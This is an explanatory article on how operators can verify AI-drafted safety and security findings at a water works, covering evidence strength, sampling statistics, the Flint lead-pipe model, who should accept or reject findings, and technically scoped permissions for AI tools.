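The order is only a rule of thumb. A copy of a pump controller's program taken from the controller this morning is better evidence of what the program contains than any physical inspection of the controller, but a backup from five years ago is little better than an old drawing. The design document is the authority on how much pressure the designers allowed for.

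Two pieces of evidence are most useful together when they would fail for different reasons. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature or voltage, and against what they can see and hear themselves. An operator standing next to a pump can hear that it's running without relying on the network, the control software or the AI.

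### Three vendors for one protocol

Gunter's company, Insane Cyber, ran three AI-assisted assessments on a network recording that raised a question only one kind of evidence could settle. The recording came from a facility with controllers, meters and data servers from about half a dozen vendors, installed over more than twenty years. Two of the runs used the company's assessment platform, Valkyrie, with different instructions about method. For the third, the team gave the recording to Claude in Anthropic's Cowork application and asked for an OT assessment, as a customer in a hurry might.

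Each of the three runs gave a different vendor for the main protocol, the rules the devices used to communicate. Wireshark, the standard program for reading recorded network traffic, could label the messages only as TCP, a widely used general transport method.

In the only correct run, the AI had looked up the port, a numbered channel for network traffic, in the vendor's official list. That was sensible, but a port number is weak evidence because software can usually use almost any port. The company settled the question by comparing the messages with a known-good recording from a laboratory running the actual product, and the two sets matched bit for bit.

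Decoding the traffic then uncovered problems that the simpler runs had missed. A device that should never have sent commands had tried hundreds of times to change values in controllers in another network zone. The controllers rejected most of the attempts, but some succeeded. Traffic in another protocol showed the billing meters repeatedly sending errors because they couldn't synchronise their clocks. Unsynchronised clocks would make it hard to work out the order of events after an incident.

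The post is a vendor's own report of an internal experiment, and it doesn't name the three vendors or explicitly say which run was right. With one recording and one run for each method, the experiment can't show which method is best. Readers need less trust in the company to learn from the disagreement, because three different answers to one question can't all be right. A majority vote wouldn't have helped, since no two runs agreed.

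The laboratory recording identified the product that used the protocol, but it couldn't show how the facility had configured its devices or whether their software was up to date. Staff at a water works can make their own known-good recording from a spare controller on a workbench, if they are certain what the spare is.

### Stale readings and shared sources

Live data can be out of date, because some control systems keep displaying the last value they received when a connection fails. Suppose the outlet chlorine at the water works has read exactly 0.8 milligrams per litre for three days. That is within the normal range of 0.5 to 1, so an AI might reasonably report that dosing is stable. But real readings vary slightly, so a flat line suggests that the reading has frozen. A technician can check in a few minutes with a hand-held test kit.

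Before relying on a reading, the reviewer should check its time stamp and how much it has varied recently. If the finding is serious, the reading is also worth comparing with one from a second instrument, although two analysers calibrated with the same bad solution will agree and both be wrong.

Documents have a similar problem. Suppose the AI took a controller's model number from a 2019 spreadsheet. An engineer looks up the controller in the maintenance database, finds the same model number and accepts the finding. But if a clerk filled the database from the spreadsheet, the match shows only that the clerk copied the number correctly. Asking the AI to summarise its source is also a weak check, because the engineer reads the model's account of the file instead of the file. It helps to ask who first recorded a fact and what that person was looking at. If it was another document, the engineer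 should trace the fact further back, to someone who looked at the device.

### The hazards of active scanning

Passive recordings miss devices that stay silent. Active scanning can find them by sending a message to every address on the network and seeing which devices reply. This is routine in an office, but in a plant it can disturb the equipment that the assessment is supposed to protect.

Many old controllers have little memory and are built to receive a few well-formed messages from a few known devices. A scanner may open dozens of connections at once or send messages in protocols the controller doesn't support. The controller can run out of connections and drop the operator's screen, or it can freeze and restart. A pump it controls may then stop or keep running at its last speed with nobody controlling it, depending on the pump's design and settings. If a valve closes suddenly, the pressure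 surge can damage a pipe.

The team can often avoid scanning. A technician can read the label on the device, and the network switch usually keeps a table of connected hardware that an engineer can read without contacting the controllers. If the team still needs to probe a controller, it should first try the exact command on a spare with the same model and software version. It can then probe one device at a time during a planned outage, with someone ready to run the pump by hand. Newer devices often tolerate a simple query in their own protocol, so the water works doesn't need to ban every query, but the team should use a spare, not the controller in service, to find out what an old chlorine controller tolerates.

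An AI tool that can start a scan itself makes this risk worse, because it could reach all 300 devices before anyone noticed that the first pump had stopped. For AI in general, CISA and its partners prefer that the plant push data out to the AI and that the AI have no persistent access to the OT network.

### Showing that something is absent

One good piece of evidence can show that a connection exists, but to show that no outside connection reaches the chlorine controllers, the team needs evidence that it looked everywhere one could be. An AI can easily draft a claim that something is absent, and a reviewer who follows the citation will find a file that shows no such connection, even if the plant has one.

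Suppose the water works records traffic for seven days at a switch that carries the messages of 240 of its 300 devices. A contractor's laptop connects for an hour once a month. The chance that the recording covers that hour is about 7 in 30, or 23%. If the laptop plugs into a switch that serves only the other 60 devices, the recording will miss it. If the team sees no outside connection, it can report only that it saw none at one switch in one week, not that the plant has none.

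People must also be able to read what they recorded. Before Gunter's company decoded the main protocol, anyone searching the recording for forbidden commands would have missed hundreds of them.

runZero's *AI in CAASM*, an opinion piece from a company that sells software for finding networked devices, points out that users can't easily tell what a language model skimmed over or omitted when it compiled an inventory. The piece also warns that a tool with 99% accuracy may be too inaccurate, since there may be only one exposed machine among 1,000 and an attacker needs only one. runZero offers no data and has an interest in the conclusion, that current AI is unhelpful for most security work and can be actively harmful. That goes too far, because a team can check an AI's inventory against the plant. But it has to do that before it believes a claim of absence.

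### How many findings to check

The water works should test all 20 high-consequence findings against the strongest evidence it can get. For a large group of minor findings, it can check a random sample to judge whether the group as a whole is reliable.

Suppose a share p of a large set of findings is false. The chance that one random check lands on a true finding is 1 − p, and the chance that n checks all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of meeting at least one false finding, the team needs this chance to be no more than 0.05, which gives

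n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If 10% of the findings are false, n is 28.4, so the team needs 29 checks.

| Share of findings that are false | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A very bad draft gives itself away almost at once, while rare errors take hundreds of checks to find.

The formula assumes a set so large that checking some findings barely changes the share of false ones among the rest. The water works has only 60 low-consequence findings, 6 of them false. Each true finding the technician checks makes the next one slightly more likely to be false, so fewer checks are needed. The chance that n checks miss all six is the number of ways to choose six findings from the 60 − n unchecked ones, divided by the number of ways to choose six from all 60. This is 5.5% with 22 checks and 4.6% with 23, so 23 checks are enough.

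The team doesn't know that six are false, so before it starts it has to decide how many false findings it could accept. It then needs a sample large enough to probably include at least one false finding if there are more than that. If all 23 findings it checked were correct, the team could be fairly confident that fewer than six of the 60 were false, but not that none were. If three were false, the sample would miss all of them 23% of the time. It would miss a single false finding 62% of the time.

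The calculation also assumes that technicians recognise every false finding they check. If they recognise only four out of five, each check in a large set with 10% false findings has an 8% chance of catching one, and the team needs 36 checks instead of 29.

The claims to check must be chosen at random, because a technician who picks the nearest cabinets will probably check the newest and best-documented equipment. *Statistical Guidance for Evaluating Unknown Service Lines*, written for water systems in Indiana, warns that any logic in the selection, such as focusing on a period of construction, can bias the results. Reviewers need only a random number generator and the row numbers of the claim register to make the selection.

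Checking a small sample also takes little work and can give early warning of false findings among the 40 medium-consequence findings, of which 16 are false. Six random checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one false finding.

### When the sample turns up an error

A sample of 23 low-consequence findings at the water works will contain 2.3 false ones on average. Suppose it contains two. The natural response is to correct those two and accept the rest, but if the unchecked findings are like the checked ones, about three of the remaining 37 are also false. (In fact there are four.)

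The team should first find out why the two were wrong. If both relied on a cable list from 2019, it can search the claim register for other findings that cite the list and check them all, including the serious ones. If the AI misread a smudged label on one photograph, the error may be isolated, but the team should check the other photographs before assuming so.

If nobody can explain the errors, the team has no good reason to trust the unchecked findings. It can check all 37, or it can mark them as provisional and have the maintenance crew confirm each fault before repairing it. The second option adds little work for minor faults because the crew has to visit the equipment anyway.

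The team should not keep drawing small samples until one has no false findings. If four of the remaining 37 findings were false, the team would have a 54% chance of missing all four by checking five more at random.

### Flint's lead pipes

Crews searching for lead water pipes have checked an AI's predictions against what is in the ground thousands of times. The AI is a statistical model quite different from the language models that draft hazard studies, but checking it poses much the same problem.

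In 2014 Flint, Michigan, changed its water source without proper corrosion control, and lead leached into the drinking water from old service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main. Nobody knew which homes had lead lines. Officials eventually found more than 100,000 handwritten index cards and a set of marked-up maps, which people at first assumed were accurate. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) reports that many of the records were wrong almost as often as they were right.

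*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared the records with pipes that people had inspected or replaced. Of 1,489 lines recorded as copper, only 1,115 were copper along their whole length. Of 84 recorded as lead, 24 were copper throughout. In an early round of digging, crews found lead at 165 of 171 homes, or 96%, when the records had implied 40%. The 96% is not representative of the whole city, because officials had chosen homes where they expected lead, mostly in three neighbourhoods.

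The researchers therefore asked for a fairer sample. Crews used a hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a water jet and sucks it up, to look at pipes across the city for as little as $250 each, compared with about $2,500 to dig up a copper line in the usual way. The researchers used the results to train a model that estimated each home's chance of having a hazardous line (lead or galvanised steel). The home's age, value and location were the most useful inputs, and the unreliable city records still helped a little. On 1,606 homes held back from training, the model was right 91.6% of the time.

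Neighbouring homes tend to have the same pipes, so a model can score well by repeating the answers for nearby homes in its training data. Such a test is another check that shares a source with what it checks. Webb and colleagues describe a stricter test in which they kept whole neighbourhoods out of the training data.

The best-known result is the hit rate, the share of investigated homes where crews found a hazardous line. Through 2017, when the city used the model, crews inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the lines at 6,228, a hit rate of 70%, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). In 2018 a new contractor, AECOM, set the predictions aside. By mid-December, crews had investigated 10,531 properties and found hazardous lines at 1,567, or 15%. The city returned to the model in 2019 after a lawsuit, and the hit rate rose back to about 70%, according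 to an *MLive* news report republished by BlueConduit, the company selling the model.

Crews are paid for empty holes too, so the hit rate matters a great deal for cost. Webb and colleagues put the price at $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a dig that finds a safe pipe. If r is the hit rate, each replacement costs on average

5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1) dollars.

At 70% this is about $6,300, and at 15% it is $22,000.

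But the drop from 70% to 15% exaggerates what the model contributed. In 2018 the mayor wanted work in every ward and at every house on selected blocks, because residents were asking why a crew had dug next door and skipped them. There were also fewer hazardous lines left to find. Abernethy and colleagues also write that in the early years their model influenced which lines the city inspected more than which it replaced, because replacement was a more political choice.

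The neighbourhood results are more convincing. AECOM ignored the predictions, so its 2018 digging accidentally tested them. These are the five voting precincts where crews dug most, plus one where the model expected a lot of lead.

| Precinct | Digs in 2018 | Predicted hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
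| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |
| 28 | 58 | 84% | 100% |

The model was very good at separating bad areas from safe ones. Its percentages were less reliable, usually too high where there was little lead and too low where there was a lot. A city could sensibly use it to decide where to dig first, but should be careful about telling a particular family that its pipe is 95% likely to be safe.

A hit rate also covers only the homes where someone dug. University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out* reports that BlueConduit's customers have achieved hit rates above 90%. A city could reach that figure by digging only at the addresses most likely to have lead, while leaving many other lead lines in the ground. The mayor's policy was slow and expensive, but it gave thousands of families an answer that didn't depend on a computer's prediction.

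Even digging did not always reveal what a pipe was made of. In mid-2018 workers found lead in lines that had seemed to be copper when the hydrovac's narrow hole exposed too little of the pipe. The city went back to full excavation.

### The federal duty to check

The Lead and Copper Rule Improvements, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in October 2024, require water systems to find their lead lines and generally replace them within ten years. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *EPA Is Right To Defend the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements* quotes an EPA estimate that about 4 million lead lines remain.

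Water utilities are challenging the rule, and a federal court was due to hear the case on 30 September 2026, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026). The present administration has defended the rule. No ruling seems to have followed, and the EPA's August guidance still treats the deadlines as binding. Systems must submit a baseline inventory by 1 November 2027, and most have until the end of 2037 to identify every unknown line.

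The rule also requires systems to check part of their inventory by looking at the pipes, unless the state grants a waiver. In a fact sheet, EPA (2024) explains that the check applies to lines listed as non-lead. This is sensible because a crew sent to replace a copper line wrongly listed as lead will discover the mistake, but no replacement crew visits a lead line listed as copper.

Some non-lead lines are exempt because there is already strong evidence for them, such as an earlier inspection at two or more points or records showing installation after a lead ban. The water system draws a random sample from the rest and looks at the outside of each pipe in at least two places. If the utility and the homeowner each own part of the line, the system must inspect both parts. If it can't get onto private property, it picks another line at random. This is practical but could bias the sample if the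 homes that refuse access differ from the others. Most systems have until the end of 2034 to finish.

A pool of fewer than 1,500 lines requires a sample of 20%. The number then rises slowly, from 322 lines for the next size up to 384 for pools above 50,000. These larger figures match the standard formula for estimating a share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, which for a very large pool is

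1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.

A sample of this size works well for estimating how common mistakes are, but less well for finding rare ones. If a city has 60,000 lines in the pool and all 384 inspections find no lead, the pool could still contain around 460 lead lines. If a small town has 1,000 lines in the pool and five are lead, a sample of 200 would miss all five about a third of the time.

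EPA's August guidance, *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026), encourages systems to use predictive models, including AI, to identify unknown lines if the state approves. A line that only a model has classified as non-lead stays in the pool of lines subject to physical checks. But if a system tests its model before November 2027 with inspections at least as strict as the rule's, it can ask the state to count those inspections and so avoid digging twice. The guidance treats human experience in a similar way. In one of its examples, a fictional operator has examined more than 200 lines and has never seen a lead one in 23 years. The state accepts a signed statement, but the operator still has to inspect a random 20% of the lines. *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (Willson, 2026) reports environmental groups' objection that the guidance dwells on obstacles and offers workarounds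 that could delay replacement.

When an inspection finds lead, the water system must report the location and the method that produced the wrong classification, and correct its inventory. The EPA also advises the water system to work out whether the mistake is isolated or the method is at fault. If the method is at fault, the water system may have to move other lines back to "unknown" and investigate them another way.

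The water works could likewise check places where the record shows no problem. Suppose the AI reported nothing about 200 of the 300 devices. If one in ten of those had a problem that a technician would recognise, inspecting 27 of them at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one problem.

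## Who decides what is real

When a technician tests an alarm and it sounds, somebody still has to decide that the test settles the question, update the claim register and cancel the repair. If nobody has explicit authority to do this, the decision tends to fall to the most senior person present or the one with the tightest deadline. The accountable decider is the named person who accepts or rejects a draft finding. Before choosing that person, an operator has to define the possible rulings and how much evidence each requires.

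### Three statuses

Three statuses are enough for a draft finding. Anything that a reviewer has left open, provisional or unresolved counts as unconfirmed.

| Status | Evidence it needs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | High consequence: the strongest evidence available, usually a test or inspection. Medium: one independent check. Low: the cited source supports the claim | The repair gets a place in the plan |
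| Unconfirmed | None, but the entry needs an owner, a date for the next check and any precaution that applies until then | The finding keeps its severity class |
| Rejected with reason | Evidence that would have looked different if the finding were true | The entry stays in the register, with the reason and the decider's name |

Every finding starts as unconfirmed and needs an owner and a date for confirming it. Maintenance crews rarely repair a fault that nobody has confirmed, so a finding without them is effectively rejected.

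A reason for rejecting a finding must bear on whether the finding is true. Under US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) guidance reprinted in Paradies (2024), an employer may decline an accident investigation team's recommendation if it documents that the team's analysis contains material factual errors, that the recommendation is not necessary to protect workers, that another measure would protect them well enough, or that the recommendation is infeasible. Only a factual error means that the team may have been wrong about the problem. The other grounds are reasons to respond differently to a problem that may well exist.

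A claim register should record whether a finding is confirmed separately from what managers decide to do about it. If a water works can't afford to replace a faulty chlorine analyser this year, the finding is still confirmed, and the managers have decided to live with the fault for now. Marking the finding rejected would take a real hazard off the list because the repair was expensive.

It does have to be possible to reject a recommendation. In comments on a proposed safety rule in Washington State, the refinery BP Cherry Point (2018) pointed out that the first draft required employers to implement all recommendations and had no process for rejecting any; a later draft added one. The refinery had an obvious interest in this, but a duty to act on every recommendation would require the water works to make 30 repairs to things that aren't broken.

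### Who may do what

| Action | Who may do it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a finding | The AI, any employee, any contractor | The finding cites a source or states that it has none |
| Verify it | A person who can reach the evidence and did not write the finding | The person records what they saw before giving an opinion |
| Accept it | The accountable decider | The evidence meets the standard for its class |
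| Reject it (low or medium) | The accountable decider | A written reason |
| Reject it (high) | The accountable decider and the safety manager | Both sign, each for a different question |
| Downgrade it | Whoever could reject it in its present class | The same standard of evidence as for a rejection |
| Reopen it | Anyone, and the AI may ask for it | New evidence, or a mistake in the old evidence |

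The AI can propose a finding but can't verify it, because the evidence has to come from another source. Verifying a finding is also a separate job from accepting it. The technician reports what happened, such as "the horn sounded when I lowered the float," and the engineer uses that report to decide whether to accept the finding. A technician who writes only "alarm fine" has already made that decision for the engineer.

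A short calculation shows how much harder it should be to reject a serious finding than to keep it open. Let p be the chance that the finding is true, H the cost of the accident if the team wrongly rejects it, and c the cost of keeping it open until somebody can test it. Rejecting it is the cheaper choice only if

p × H < c, or p < c / H.

Suppose a draft finding at the water works is that a relief valve, which protects the main pipe from pressure surges, has seized. Nobody can test the valve until an outage in two weeks. Having an operator watch the pressure more closely until then would cost $3,000, while a burst main would cost $600,000. The team should therefore reject the finding without a test only if the chance that it is true is below 0.5%. Even if an engineer is 95% sure that the valve works, rejecting the finding would save $3,000 but carry an expected loss of $30,000. The same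 engineer, if equally sure that an office printer's label is correct, could reasonably reject a finding that it is wrong at once, because a mistake might cost $100 and another check $20.

*CIP-014-4* (2025), a draft standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), sets a similar default for studies of what happens to the grid after an attack on a substation. Planners must make the pessimistic assumption that protective equipment disconnects a short circuit slowly, from a distance, unless they can technically substantiate a faster time.

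Requiring a second signature to reject a high-consequence finding adds little work. If the engineer at the water works rejects 80% of the false findings and 5% of the true ones, about seven of the 20 high-consequence findings would need a second signature. The two people should answer different questions so that neither simply relies on the other. The engineer signs that the evidence contradicts the finding, and the safety manager signs that the test could have supported it, which a glance at an old drawing could not have done.

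Downgrading a finding needs the same authority as dismissing it because it can have the same effect. Moving the relief valve finding from high to low puts the repair behind the printer labels, and nobody has to state that the valve works. Merging a serious finding into a vaguer one, or rewording it until it sounds harmless, should count as a downgrade too.

Anyone should be able to reopen a rejected finding, including a night operator who has just noticed unusual pressure changes. The finding immediately returns to unconfirmed, and someone other than the person who rejected it checks it again, because few people look hard for proof of their own mistakes.

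### Choosing the accountable decider

Four people could plausibly rule on findings at a plant, and each has a different weakness.

| Candidate | Knowledge of this plant | Independence | Schedule pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant engineer | Best, including changes that nobody drew | Poor for equipment the engineer designed or maintains | High, since the engineer also has to keep the plant running |
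| Outside assessor | Limited, though often strong on method and on similar plants | Fairly good, but the operator pays and may hire again | High under a fixed fee |
| Safety manager | Broad but rarely detailed | Good if the manager does not report to the head of production | Moderate |
| Regulator | Mostly from documents | Best | Varies with deadlines and staffing |

The plant engineer is the best person to judge most findings, because wrong findings often look right to anyone who doesn't know the equipment. The exception is findings about equipment that the engineer programmed or has maintained for years. For example, an engineer who disconnected an alarm and forgot to reconnect it is the wrong person to judge whether it works. At the water works, the control engineer could judge most findings, and the shift supervisor could judge those about the control engineer's own work.

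An outside assessor has no past decisions at the plant to defend, but may be influenced by the client paying for the assessment. An inspection manual from the NRC (1989) describes one way to address this, in which the company building a reactor hired an independent contractor to verify the design and the regulator's staff evaluated the contractor's programme. A small water utility has nobody to evaluate the assessor's work in this way, but it can have the assessor report to the board instead of the manager whose budget pays for repairs.

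The safety manager is better as a second signatory than as the main decider. A manager who has to rule on pump controllers, chlorine chemistry and network settings will end up asking the plant engineer about most of them, and the register will then name the manager for decisions the engineer effectively made.

Regulators are the most independent, but if they decided whether each finding was real, the operator could stop trying to understand its own hazards. They also see only what the operator sends them, and the NRC has deadlines to meet and has lost staff. A regulator is better suited to judging whether the operator decides well.

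A committee spreads responsibility, though it may look like the safe compromise. Stein recommends that whoever approves an AI-generated finding be clearly responsible for whether it is correct, and be unable to shift that responsibility to the team, the procedure or the tool's past accuracy. He adds that a formal duty to review independently will fail if managers penalise people who challenge the AI, through schedule pressure or damage to their reputation. How managers treat an engineer who keeps four findings open the week before an outage will show whether they support independent review in practice.

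### How existing rules separate author and judge

Regulators found ways to keep people from approving their own work long before AI wrote any of it. These methods differ in how independent the checker must be from the author.

The US nuclear quality rules in *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50* require companies to verify each design, for example by a review, an alternative calculation or a test. The checkers must be "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", but they may work for the same organisation.

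The grid standard CIP-014, which covers physical attacks on important substations, requires a transmission owner to "have an unaffiliated third party verify the risk assessment" that identifies which substations are critical. Unaffiliated means that neither company controls the other and that no third company controls both. The verifier must be a registered grid planner or have experience in transmission analysis. The owner makes the final decision, but if the verifier recommends adding or removing a substation, the owner has 60 days to do so or to document a technical reason for refusing. According to Mejia's *Physical Security*, version 3 of the standard is still in force, and auditors in 2026 are concentrating on the threat evaluations and security plans that follow from the risk assessment.

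OSHA's rule on highly hazardous chemicals relies on a team with different kinds of knowledge rather than a separate checker. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the employer must assign the hazard analysis to "a team with expertise in engineering and process operations". The team must include "at least one employee who has experience and knowledge specific to the process", and one member who knows the method of analysis. An operator can therefore contradict an engineer before anyone writes the result down. The employer must also document how it resolved each recommendation, keep those records for the life of the process, and give employees access to the analysis, so that people who work beside a valve can see that somebody has declared it safe.

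Each of these approaches catches a different kind of mistake. A second engineer is good at finding slips in a calculation, and an outside company is better placed to challenge an assumption that everyone at the plant shares. An operator on the team may know that the plant no longer matches its drawings. The water works can use part of each approach by having each finding verified by someone who did not write it, having an outsider review the serious rejections once a year, and including at least one equipment operator throughout.

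AI drafting makes it less obvious who the author is. Suppose the control engineer chose the files, wrote the prompts and tidied up the draft, and one of the files was an old network diagram that the engineer thought was current. The engineer did not write the findings, but that diagram probably shaped dozens of them. The safest reading of the nuclear rule is that this engineer is an author and somebody else has to verify the result. A second AI model could supply an alternative calculation, but a person would still have to judge whether the calculation answers the right question.

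### When the expert and the AI disagree

When an expert and an AI disagree, the expert is sometimes wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists who had already solved them. The best system, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to get several wrong. When the team went back to the physicists, it found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected them, the model's answer was right in every one of these cases, giving it a score of 49 out of 50.

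That isn't a reason to side with the AI in general. Other models made mistakes that would have been obvious to an expert. Two of them took five-dimensional formulas from a published paper and applied them to a four-dimensional problem, an error similar to describing the wrong plant in a safety assessment. Even Astra declared two solvable problems impossible when it had no internet access. Chandra and colleagues found that two other problems didn't fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was acceptable. The same ambiguity arises at a plant when the AI reports an alarm as disabled because the software ignores it, and the engineer disagrees because the wire is in place.

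Unlike a hazard team, the physicists had chosen problems with checkable answers and could redo the calculation. They looked again because the answers differed, so they would probably have missed a mistake that both they and the model had made.

Letting the expert win every dispute works less well as the AI improves, for the same reason that review does. The table shows the share of disputes that the reviewer at the water works would lose, at the same rejection rates of 80% and 5%.

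| Findings | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 high-consequence | 6.4 | 0.6 | 9% |
| 60 low-consequence | 4.8 | 2.7 | 36% |
| All 120 | 24 | 4.5 | 16% |
| 120 from a better AI, 6 of them false | 4.8 | 5.7 | 54% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. With the current draft, the reviewer is right in about five out of six disputes, so always siding with the AI would be a serious mistake. With the better AI, the reviewer is wrong in slightly more than half of disputes. The team doesn't know how many findings are false, so it can't tell which row applies, and any rule that decides in advance who is right could be badly wrong.

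The team should therefore settle each dispute with evidence that would look different depending on who is right. Neither the engineer's seniority nor the AI's record is evidence about this particular valve. The engineer and the draft's author (or whoever speaks for the draft) each write down what they expect to see, and a third person goes and looks. If a check takes an hour on average, settling all 28 or 29 rejections takes about a week and a half of the two reviewers' time. A team that can't spare that much time can start with the high-consequence rejections, which take seven hours. If nobody can look soon, the finding stays unconfirmed and keeps its present class.

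Experienced engineers' knowledge of the plant is often evidence, once they say what they saw and when. A colleague can check a statement like "I replaced that pump's pressure switch in March", unlike "I know that pump", and it may well settle the disagreement.

Some disputes have no decisive test. The AI may predict that an operator would miss a chlorine alarm during a storm, and the supervisor may disagree. A drill would help, but it wouldn't reproduce a real emergency. Somebody has to make a judgment, and the register should record it as one, along with the opposing view. Better evidence about the plant won't settle how much risk the town should accept. That decision belongs to the managers and the people they answer to.

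### Vulnerability reports that were false, then true

Software maintainers have had many disputes over whether a reported flaw is real. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in billions of devices, and its small security team long paid rewards to people who reported vulnerabilities. Language models made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours.

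When 5% of reports are real, the team reads 20 to find one vulnerability. If three people spend an hour on each report, finding that vulnerability takes 60 hours, most of them worked by volunteers. Sending a false report takes a minute or two, so the sender has little reason to check it first.

A few months later, Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, sent Stenberg a long list of possible faults in curl that he had found with AI code-analysis tools. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg wrote that the list had already led to about 50 fixes. The bugs were real, though most were ordinary and few affected security. If curl had rejected every report written with AI, it would have discarded these findings.

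Junk reports kept arriving, and Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he reported that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5%. Ending the payments was sensible because it removed the incentive to send unchecked reports while still allowing people like Rogers to submit their findings.

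AI developers have published much higher rates. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that professional reviewers had checked 198 vulnerability reports from its model Claude Mythos Preview by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. These figures measure agreement on severity, so they can't be compared directly with curl's 5%, and they could be inflated if the reviewers saw the model's rating before giving their own. But Anthropic had people validate reports before sending them to maintainers, which leaves the work of checking to the organisation that runs the AI. The water works should likewise filter a draft before it reaches the two people who know the plant.

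People usually settle software disputes with a demonstration, such as a file that makes the program crash. This establishes that the fault exists, but honest experts can still disagree about whether it is a vulnerability, because an attacker may have no way of reaching it. Plants have the same problem. For example, a pump controller at a water works may contain a flawed web server that somebody switched off years ago. The finding is confirmed, but its severity is low while the server is off, and reviewers should note in the register that the severity needs to be reassessed if the server is switched on.

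### Whether a signature only moves the blame

Some critics think that naming a responsible person protects the organisation more than the plant. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator instead protects the technology and the company behind it, by absorbing the blame. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on the errors of operators who had only partial control.

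In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the promise of oversight also helps agencies justify using flawed tools. He proposes that an agency show that a tool is appropriate and produce evidence that the planned oversight works before it starts using either.

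This could happen at the water works. The managers cut the review from 115 hours to 40, which leaves 20 minutes for each finding. The control engineer signs all 120 findings. A year later a pump fails in a way that the draft had described, in a finding the engineer rejected. The investigators find only the engineer's name in the register, not the names of the managers who cut the hours.

The best reply is that accountability reduced errors in experiments. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), which Stein cites, students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than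 those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

Professionals were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and told some of them that they would be accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, though careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Stating in a job description that a reviewer is accountable is therefore unlikely to achieve much by itself.

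Being sceptical of the machine doesn't seem to be enough either. The students in Skitka's flight simulator thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the real figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong advice they received. Stein describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator.

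Whom people answer to also affects their decisions. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, cites research in which people made worse decisions because they anticipated what a third party wanted. An engineer who answers to the head of production may learn to reject whatever would delay the next start-up. Someone other than the head of production should judge the engineer's rulings, based on whether they were right on the evidence available.

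The critics and the experimenters mostly address different questions. Accountability can make people check more carefully, but it can't give them more hours, a key to the cabinet or knowledge they don't have. None of the experiments examined who takes the blame after an accident, so their results don't address Elish's point about fairness. An operator can meet Green's demand for evidence by measuring whether its reviewers catch errors, instead of assuming that a signature proves they do.

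An operator can also make the arrangement fairer. The decider needs the authority to leave a finding unconfirmed without asking permission. Each signature should state what the person checked, so that nobody later mistakes "I opened the cited source" for "I tested the valve". The plant manager should also sign for the hours and access that the reviewers received. If the managers at the water works cut the review to 40 hours, their names then go into the register next to that decision.

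## What the AI may read, propose and change

A wrong draft finding does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an AI tool connected to the plant can do harm before anyone reviews the draft, for example by sending an old controller a message it can't handle. The operator therefore has to decide what the tool can reach before the first pass begins.

A scoped permission is a technically enforced limit on which data an AI may read and which actions it may take. For example, an AI running on a computer with no network path to the controllers can't contact them, whatever its instructions are. An instruction not to contact the controllers isn't a scoped permission, because the AI could still contact them.

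### A ladder of permissions

Permissions form a rough ladder, and the AI can do more damage the higher it goes.

| Rung | Example at the water works | Technical means | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a copy | Read last week's network recording | One-way transfer to a separate computer | The copy is out of date, or somebody steals it |
| Read live data | Read the current chlorine level | Read-only account on a server between the AI and the plant | The reading has frozen, or too many requests slow the equipment |
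| Propose a change | Ask staff to block commands from an operator screen | Account that can open a change request but can't log in to equipment | A hurried reviewer approves a bad request |
| Act after approval | Send one query to one controller | Credential that works for that command and device, for one hour | The approver misunderstands the command |
| Act within fixed bounds | Adjust chlorine dosing within a set range | Limits on the size and frequency of each change, enforced by separate equipment | Several permitted changes do harm together |

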